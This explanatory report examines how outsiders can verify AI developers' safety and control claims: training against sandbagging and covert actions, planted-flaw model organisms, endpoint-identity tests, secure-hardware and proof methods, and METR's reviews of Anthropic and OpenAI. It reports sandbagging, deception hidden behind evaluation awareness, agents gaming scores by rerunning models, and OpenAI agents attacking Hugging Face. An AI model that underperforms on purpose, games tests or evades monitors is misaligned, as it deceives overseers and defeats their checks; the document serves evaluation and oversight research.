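Training against sandbagging seems to require comparatively few resources. In AISI's auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct example of the test task restored every sandbagging model's full performance. They recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging.

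Training worked only when the example came from the task on which the model was holding back. Training the model to stop refusing didn't work. A developer might therefore train a model on programming, see its scores rise, and still have a model that holds back on hacking. To rule this out, an outsider would have to know which tasks the developer used, or train the model on more tasks.

Honest models sometimes improved after this training too. This is a serious problem for an investigator trying to tell whether a model was sandbagging, but a minor one for a company that only wants the model to show the ability. Taylor and colleagues also caution that planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises on its own.

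Someone with the weights may not need to train the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) changed models' activations instead, and on eleven password-locked models this recovered hidden ability about as well as fine-tuning did. On locked models that other researchers had released, the method recovered 99 per cent of the lost performance in one version of Mistral, but only 44 per cent in Gemma. An API customer can't use this method on a closed model, so they still need either a fine-tuning service or the developer's help.

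### The developer trains and an outsider tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research worked together on a safeguard that changes the model. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how they trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. The principles ban covert actions, which the study defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

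OpenAI did most of the training and supplied the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and the analysis, but it also built training environments, and the two teams shared the training and test data. Apollo had limited access to the models' raw chains of thought throughout the project. The test situations were meant to differ from the training. Different researchers built them independently, and they included more than 180 environments across 26 evaluations.

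| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | About 33-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in chats resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% | About 2-fold |

The last row comes from an internal OpenAI test with a different method, so the reductions aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference is large, and OpenAI doesn't fully understand it. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, which increased after the training.

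As an extreme example of how much awareness could matter, suppose a model acts covertly in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 35 per cent of the time, its measured rate is 0.20 × 0.65, or 13 per cent. If training only raises its suspicion to 98 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.20 × 0.02, or 0.4 per cent. These two measured rates match o3's, but the model in this example is just as deceptive in real use as it was before training.

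The truth is probably less bleak, since deception also fell by half in the more realistic chats. But OpenAI acknowledges that training might either remove scheming or teach a model to hide it better, and that both look the same from outside. Ordinary reinforcement learning to improve the models' abilities also made them more aware of being tested. Apollo found some evidence about which explanation was right in the models' raw reasoning, which only the developer could provide.

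This arrangement gave an outside organisation influence over the test, but it also made Apollo less independent of the result than a team that had taken no part in the training. A stricter version could keep the shared work but have a third organisation hold a set of test situations that neither the trainers nor the main testers see.

### The developer trains and an outsider reviews the method

METR had a much smaller role in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it for harm. It trained a near-final checkpoint to stop refusing and to perform better in biology and hacking, using the same reinforcement learning software as for its reasoning models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

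The trained model did worse on most tests than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In the simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group accepted the conclusion that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level in either field. OpenAI did not release the adversarially trained versions.

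METR (2025) reviewed the method from an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini after similar training. It then met the researchers. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions for bringing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and the suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Some affected the training itself. For example, OpenAI added data that more closely resembled a biology test. METR also asked how many of the model's failures were refusals and how many showed a lack of ability. OpenAI says it adopted nine recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be an urgent request for clear criteria for the "High" level, which METR counts as only partly met. OpenAI told METR it had internal thresholds but didn't share them.

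A review can improve an experiment with very little computing power, but the reviewer has to accept the developer's account of what it ran. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions.

Because OpenAI released the weights, outsiders can also check its results by training gpt-oss themselves. A result well above OpenAI's would show that the company had underestimated the risk. A lower result would reveal little, because OpenAI had better training software and some private data. Wallace and colleagues admit that even their own training may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability, partly because their data were limited.

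### Repeating the training on open models

Small open-weight models let researchers run the whole cycle many times. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers looked for ordinary open models that already had these failures and plenty of room to improve, rather than planting the failures themselves.

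For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model and compared results for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the trained models, so the agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also held back another benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, to see whether the improvement carried over.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark. Each search tried roughly 150 methods and used about 75 GPU-hours of training, which would cost $300 if a GPU rents for $4 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would add $960 at the reported $4 an hour per agent. A university group could afford this, and Anthropic has published the software.

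In the searches, Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent reran the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. A developer with unlimited attempts at an outsider's hidden test could do the same, so the outsider should limit the attempts and keep one set of questions for the end.

The check on general ability was weak and would usually miss a drop of up to about 11 points. All ten chosen models became worse at following precise instructions. In five of the failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. A control evaluation should count a loss like that in its usefulness figure.

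In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for a model that outsiders couldn't get, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the checkpoint scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet had selected its method using the same type of audit, so the 65 per cent is probably inflated. But the researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested, a sensible precaution after the OpenAI study.

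Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is step 5 of the cycle and the most expensive step for a flagship model.

### What a planted flaw can show

Benchmarks exist for ordinary failures such as sycophancy, but not for a secret plan to sabotage code. To test training against such a plan, researchers usually need a model organism, which is a model given a known flaw on purpose, so they can check whether the training removes it. If the training fails on even a simple planted flaw, the developer has good reason to worry.

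Success is harder to interpret, because planted flaws can be fragile or obvious. Harmless training may erase them, as *Shared SFT Lessons* found for trained behaviours more generally. Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 released models that each followed a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. On average, these models kept 86 per cent of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47 per cent of its score for how natural its reasoning looked. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the loss. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* makes a similar criticism of existing models with planted flaws and argues for more natural ones.

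Wang and colleagues therefore suggest checking that the model shows the flaw when it should and not otherwise, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise resembles the original model in its answers and activations. An outsider with API access can do most of this but can't compare the activations.

How researchers plant the flaw also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read the models' activations still found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others.

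In one method, Szablewski and colleagues repeated a stage of the original developer's training and worked the quirk into its data. They could do this because they used OLMo, whose developer has published the model's entire training process and data. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than those with a quirk added at the end. The study tested tools for finding flaws, not training to remove them, but a flaw that is represented differently inside the model may well respond differently to training too. A developer that tests its safeguard only on flaws added at the end could therefore be testing it only on easy cases.

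Building more model organisms can't show how often real models develop such flaws, because the researchers chose which flaws to plant. How often they do depends on the developer's training.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

An outsider who can't train a closed model has to judge how well results from an open model apply to it. The direction of an effect seems more likely to transfer than its size. In Chen and colleagues' study, the chosen methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the originals. That is encouraging, but the original models had at most 7 billion parameters, and a flagship model is probably larger than them by a much greater factor.

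Some flaws barely appear in the stand-in model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment in training models on insecure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned on unrelated subjects, but the effect was consistent in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment also emerged only after the models had nearly finished learning the coding task. An outsider who used a small model, or stopped training early, could have concluded that the danger didn't exist.

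The original training matters too, and outsiders can rarely separate its effect from the effect of model size. OpenAI gave gpt-oss its latest safety training at the time, so gpt-oss is a better stand-in for OpenAI's closed models than Qwen is. But gpt-oss dates from August 2025, and its safety training may differ from that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can repeat OLMo's original training, but the version in Szablewski and colleagues' study has only about a billion parameters.

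An outsider can check a stand-in by making a prediction before the developer runs the test:

1. Apply the same safeguard training to several sizes of one model family, and see how the effect changes with size.
2. Repeat it on similar-sized models from other developers, to see how much the original training matters.
3. Publish a predicted range for the closed model.
4. Ask the developer to train one checkpoint in the same way and report the result.

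Suppose the training removes 90 per cent of the misbehaviour at 3 billion parameters, 80 per cent at 10 billion and 70 per cent at 30 billion. Extending the trend gives about 60 per cent at 100 billion. If the training removes close to 60 per cent in the developer's model of that size, the outsider has some reason to trust the stand-ins for similar safeguards. If it removes only 20 per cent, the stand-ins differ from the closed model in some way that matters, and the outsider shouldn't use them as evidence that its training works. The developer has to do only one training run, and the outsider does the rest.

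## Can a developer's reported result be checked from outside the company?

When a developer publishes a control result, outsiders can often run a similar experiment through the public API, but rarely the same one, because the developer may have tested a different model, filters or settings from those available to customers. How much outsiders can check depends mostly on what the developer discloses.

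### What a reader needs to know

Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards stop 85 per cent of sabotage attempts. To judge that figure, a reader needs to know:

- The exact model version. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic mentions rare cases of active obfuscation by previous versions of the model, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.
- The environment, including the tasks, the tools and the kind of harm.
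- The adversary's effort: which model played the part, how long the red team worked, and whether it could improve its attacks after seeing the monitor's scores.
- The monitor, its prompt and what it read.
- The threshold and the share of honest work above it.
- The number of trials, and how many were independent.
- The exclusions, such as refusals, crashes and experiments that the developer never reported.

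Unreported experiments can distort a result even if every published number is correct. If the true catch rate is 85 per cent and a developer runs a 100-trial test five times but publishes only the best result, the published rate will be about 89 per cent on average.

A developer could give most of these facts in a few sentences, for example: "The 3 March version of the model made 200 sabotage attempts in a simulated software company. Four people spent six weeks designing the attacks. The monitor read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and caught 170 attempts at a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of honest changes. The 200 attempts exclude 12 runs in which the model refused."

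### What one risk report discloses

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report is often specific. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts 186 pages and considers almost all of the material new.

The risk report is only partly helpful to outsiders on the model version. It discusses two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2, and describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Readers know roughly how strong Model 2 is, but they can't test it because Anthropic doesn't plan to release it.

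Anthropic runs two monitors over internal traffic after the work is done and reports how much of each kind of traffic they sample. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 reviews all the output that common internal agent tools produce with extended reasoning. Outsiders can learn from this which model does the checking and how much it covers, but not how much misbehavior it catches.

Anthropic also argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, such as planning without revealing the plan in their reasoning. thezvi thinks this is probably true for now but notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such abilities might recognise. As an outsider, he finds several of Anthropic's later claims hard to assess. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can request an external review of the risk report but had not done so.

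The risk report includes facts that no customer could have discovered, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Publishing such failures makes the rest of the report somewhat more credible, though readers can't tell what Anthropic left out. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

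### Proposals for standard reports

A standard reporting format could make omissions easier to notice. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation come with a structured account of who ran it, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

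The researchers used these headings to score 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no account) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how evaluators were selected and paid. The low score for access and resources matters because readers need that information to judge a red team, though reporting may have improved since.

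*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a more technical checklist for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the result, and which results would have changed their conclusion. Much of this would suit a control evaluation, but a control version would have to add entries for a monitor's threshold and false alarms. For details too sensitive to publish, the paper suggests that an independent third party see the material and contribute a statement.

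*Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the questions of whether the results came from a different version than the one released and whether the developer left any evaluations unreported. It also covers cryptographic commitments, which can help answer the second question. Before testing, the developer runs its plan through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. After testing, it releases the plan, and anyone can recompute the code to check that it matches. The codes would differ if the developer had changed the threshold or the number of trials in the plan.

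### Repeating the test through an API

An outsider can repeat more of the work as the developer publishes more material:

1. With the monitor's score for each transcript, an outsider can recalculate the catch rate and see how it changes at other thresholds. This doesn't even require an API.
2. With the transcripts and the monitor's prompt, an outsider can have the same monitor score them again, provided that the monitor is on sale. Scoring 1,200 code changes would cost about $90 at the earlier estimate.
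3. With the environment and the attack policy, an outsider can run the whole experiment on a public model.

Anthropic has sold Opus 4.6 to customers, so if it published the monitor's prompt and a set of simulated attacks, outsiders could test the monitor without calling Model 2. But publishing the prompt might help an attacker or a future model avoid detection.

The third step is what most people mean by replication, and it is difficult when the model available to outsiders differs from the one the developer tested. The developer may have used an internal model, an early checkpoint, a version it has since retired, or the public model with its filters off. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the model, the surrounding software or the test is private. Developers may also modify public benchmarks. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed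 a public biology test from multiple choice to open-ended questions, which made the test harder and the scores difficult to compare.

Suppose the developer reports that its safeguards caught 170 of 200 attacks, and an outsider's replication catches 150 of 200. The gap is 10 points, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 200) ≈ 0.08

The two experiments therefore probably differ. But the outsider may have found better attacks, the public model may be a stronger adversary, or a filter may have blocked the attacks that were easiest to catch. If the outsider had caught 160 attacks, the gap could easily have been due to chance.

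A developer could make replication much more informative by also running the same test on a model that customers can call. Suppose it reports that the safeguards stop 85 per cent of attacks by the internal model and 90 per cent by the public one. If outsiders also get about 90 per cent with the public model, they have some reason to trust the developer's method, and so to give more weight to the 85 per cent figure they can't check.

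### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Outsiders may also want to know whether the model they are calling is the one the developer tested. Asking the model doesn't work, because Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a system prompt could often make other companies' models claim to be Meta's Llama. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. Even with randomness switched off, the outputs of two open models never matched exactly between commercial services and the researchers' own machines, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

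The alternative is a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to both endpoints many times and compares the collections of answers. If the endpoints serve the same model, an answer from one should resemble the other's answers as much as it resembles other answers from its own endpoint. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this is from being true:

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

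Here *x* and *x*′ are answers from endpoint *P*, *y* and *y*′ are answers from endpoint *Q*, *k* is a score for how similar two answers are, and E means the average. The formula adds the average similarity between answers from *P* to the average similarity between answers from *Q*, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an answer from *P* and an answer from *Q*.

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. *P* answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time and *Q* 60 per cent. Two answers from *P* match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from *Q* match with probability 0.52. An answer from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The result is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If both endpoints answered "yes" equally often, the result would be zero.

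Real samples never give exactly zero, so the tester has to estimate how large a distance could arise by chance. One method is to pool the two endpoints' answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the endpoints differ.

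*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to language models, scoring the similarity of two answers by the number of positions at which they had the same token or character. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting altered versions of a model. Some versions carried a watermark, and others were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with less precision to save money.

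The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A different setting or a software error could also cause a flag, so a flag doesn't prove that a provider secretly used another model. But one endpoint's answers differed from the published model's about as much as an entirely different model's did.

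To use this test on a control result, outsiders need answers from the model the developer tested. The developer could publish a few hundred, along with the prompts and settings, and outsiders could compare them with the public endpoint's answers. This would reveal honest mistakes and unannounced changes, but a dishonest developer could evade it by generating the published answers with the public model.

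The prompts should also resemble the evaluation's tasks, because two versions of a model may respond similarly in chat but behave differently as agents. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to agents' tool choices, counting two actions as similar only if the model chose the same option in the same kind of situation.

### Partial substitution and closed models

A provider could answer most requests with the real model and the rest with another model. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantised version produced 20 per cent of the answers, the MMD test raised an alarm only about 5 per cent of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. They also describe a provider that recognises test questions and sends only those to the real model.

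*API-TAIL* (2026), published in October by TokenRhythm Technologies, handles mixtures better. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as temperature, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents in API fees, it detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but in another setting it never detected the substitution. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest endpoints.

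However, *API-TAIL* needs the advertised model's weights to calculate the surprise, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method that needs only text and a trusted endpoint. The method requests random numbers or strings, because models have characteristic biases when generating them. For pairs of models that were different enough, it detected a 30 per cent substitution 85 per cent of the time on average.

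The same method flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. The researchers attribute this to real differences in precision and software, so a sensitive test can flag two endpoints even when both serve the model they advertise. They also cite other researchers who trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

Some of the cheapest methods for detecting changes in a model need features that the flagship APIs no longer offer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints for more than four months, using the log-probability of a single token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text output, at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model can change the answer.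 But it works at low temperature, which customers of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can't select.

### Running the evaluation in secure hardware

*DiFR* (2025) notes that tests like maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) check whether outputs are statistically consistent with a reference model. These tests can't show that a particular model produced a particular transcript. Secure hardware can provide evidence of this without giving outsiders the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes secure hardware among the safeguards for outside testing.

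The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the computer's owner can't read or alter while it runs. An evaluation could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights. The developer and the evaluator agree on the test software, including the environment, the monitor and the scorer, and publish its hash too.
2. The secure processor loads the weights and the software and calculates their hashes itself.
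3. The evaluation runs inside the protected area.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the hashes and the result, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called attestation.
5. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compare the hashes with the published ones.

The signed statement proves that this software, running with these weights, produced this result, as long as the chip is secure and its manufacturer is honest. But a developer could still run the test 20 times and publish only the statement for the best result, unless it had committed to the number of runs in advance.

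The slowdown from secure hardware seems acceptable. Cai and colleagues measured it in 2025 with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. When 64 requests arrived at once, the secure mode reduced total output by about 3 per cent and increased the wait for the first token by 16 per cent. The slowdown may differ for a flagship model that runs across many processors. The larger obstacle is that developers must adopt the hardware and outsiders must be able to inspect the software behind the hash, since a hash of unknown code proves very little.

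A developer could also use attestation on its public API. If customers received a signed hash of the weights with the model's answers, they could check without a statistical test whether the model on sale was the one in the published evaluation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement would be "the model we committed to produced this output from this input", and the weights would stay secret. It relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer:

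1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that depends on every weight. It can't later claim that the code belongs to a different model.
2. The developer runs the model on the agreed input and publishes the output. If the model chooses tokens at random, the developer also has to fix the source of randomness beforehand, or it could keep trying until it got an output it liked.
3. Software turns the whole calculation into a huge set of equations, and produces a proof that the developer knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy the equations.
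4. Anyone can check the proof, usually with far less work than it took to create.

Creating the proof is the slow part. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Newer systems are faster, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial.

A control evaluation would need millions of proofs, because each output token is a separate prediction. At the earlier estimate of 30 steps per task and 2,000 output tokens per step, 200 attacks produce 12 million tokens. Even if a future system could prove one token per second, proving them all would take 139 days.

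Spot checks could make this more practical. The developer would first commit to all 6,000 steps, and the evaluator would then choose 150 at random for the developer to prove. If the developer had faked 2 per cent of the steps, the evaluator would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. At one token per second, those proofs would take three and a half days. If the developer had faked only one or two decisive steps, a sample this small would probably miss them.

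### What neither proof can establish

Both methods prove that a calculation took place, but not that it was a good test. Secure hardware will sign the 85 per cent result whether the red team tried only crude attacks or did six weeks of expert work. A proof also can't show that the simulated company resembles the real one, that the labels are correct or that the model didn't deliberately underperform.

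A proof about a test also doesn't show that the same safeguards operate in deployment. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web, citing the August risk report, says those classifiers did not run on 133 million contractor chats between then and April 2026. Even a perfect proof of how well the classifiers performed in a test would not have revealed this.

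Attesting the real monitor would help a little, since it could show which program had checked a given piece of work. To show that nothing bypassed the monitor, the company would also need a complete and trustworthy record of everything its agents did. Even a complete record of alerts wouldn't show whether the reviewer who opened an alert understood it. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, the highest of which lets an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

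## What can evaluators check when a developer lets them in?

An evaluator needs a company's help to find out how much of its agents' work the company monitors, or what its staff do with an alert. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators read confidential drafts, question staff and, most recently, work inside the companies. The evaluators have corrected several claims and found problems that no API customer could have seen. But the companies have usually decided what the evaluators could examine, and sometimes what they could publish.

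### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An evaluator needs comparatively little access to review a case that the developer has already written. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. The report describes itself as practice for obligations that the company might later adopt. Anthropic published it in October 2025, alongside an internal review and an outside review by METR.

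According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. Over about ten weeks, METR also sent written questions and spoke to staff. Its task was to judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, and it didn't run a control evaluation.

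The most useful part of the process may have been a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model directly on the content of its chain of thought. Such training can make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the amount may not have been negligible, which it might never have noticed otherwise. It then revised parts of its report.

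METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on the company's answers.

Anthropic gave METR private evidence of its monitors' accuracy. METR considered testing the monitors on MALT, its public set of labelled transcripts, but decided against it because the behaviours in MALT didn't closely match those Anthropic was looking for. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on model organisms or on incidents that people had identified. Either test would have come closer to a control evaluation than anything in the review.

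METR agreed that the overall risk was low, but disputed some of the reasoning. It thought Opus 4 might pursue misaligned aims, or recognise a test, without writing anything about it. Anthropic's tests and monitors would then be less reliable than the company claimed. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

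### What METR learned about Opus 4.6

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about Claude Opus 4.6. Some answers changed how much the published evidence could support. For example, Anthropic had used a model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those.

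Anthropic also disclosed problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6's true performance was probably lower than the reported score. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

METR's two main objections were that Anthropic relied on artificial tests without studying how often the model recognised them, and that it had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. Its evidence on those limits came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. According to the risk report, none of them thought that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but five had first said that this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected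 that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but couldn't tell how much.

METR also recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10 per cent of use to nearly 100 per cent. If a monitor catches 85 per cent of the harmful sessions it reads but reads only a random 10 per cent of all sessions, it catches 8.5 per cent of all harmful sessions.

METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about ordinary use, but a company deciding whether to release a model won't have it. It is also weak evidence about what the same model could do with access to the developer's own code.

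In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report's section on the risk that a model could automate research and development. METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion and that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. In October and November, METR published reviews of the sections on misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report.

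### Redactions and good faith

A reviewer who has read the full text can tell the public whether a redaction matters. In March, METR examined the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. It checked whether each redaction matched the reason given, whether the need for secrecy outweighed the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR thought Anthropic could safely publish some information from one passage, but the redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

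Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic made no changes in 2025. In March 2026, METR rephrased one minor point that revealed too much about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic had a general right to veto the March review, and METR hopes to exclude that right from future agreements.

METR acknowledged a more basic weakness, which is that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith. It said its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. For example, Anthropic investigated its own answer on the checklist and reported that it had been wrong, but a developer that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated the first answer.

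### The four-company pilot

For its *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR tested internal models itself. The assessment covered a month ending on 16 March 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval.

METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. It had less freedom to publish when it later tested a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied a version without the usual safeguards and gave METR access to the raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. An evaluator can therefore have good access to a model and still have little control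 over what it publishes.

The pilot had a different weakness, which was that any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If five companies joined such a pilot and the one with the worst monitoring withdrew after reading its private report, the public report would cover only the other four. The industry would look safer than it was, and readers could not tell that a company had withdrawn.

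The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

METR says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these terms and how hard it fought redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices make the report much less useful to someone who wants to know which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards, but they don't make its findings wrong, and METR stands by those findings.

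### Six days at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave outsiders a chance to study a real failure of control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, a delay that no API test could have revealed.

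According to Goyal and colleagues, two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

The researchers couldn't query the model, which was a serious restriction. They could study what the agents had done, but couldn't put the model in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same again, or something worse. They also couldn't change one detail, such as a warning in the prompt, to find out whether the change would have prevented the attack.

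OpenAI had planned for the investigation to take two days. Reuters reports that it grew to three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have based their findings on an incomplete record. On any short visit, it helps if the evaluator can compare the transcripts with an independent list of everything the agents ran.

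The amount of material was also a problem. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions by the attackers in its own analysis. Three people each reading one action a minute for eight hours a day would get through 8,640 in six days, about half. The researchers therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

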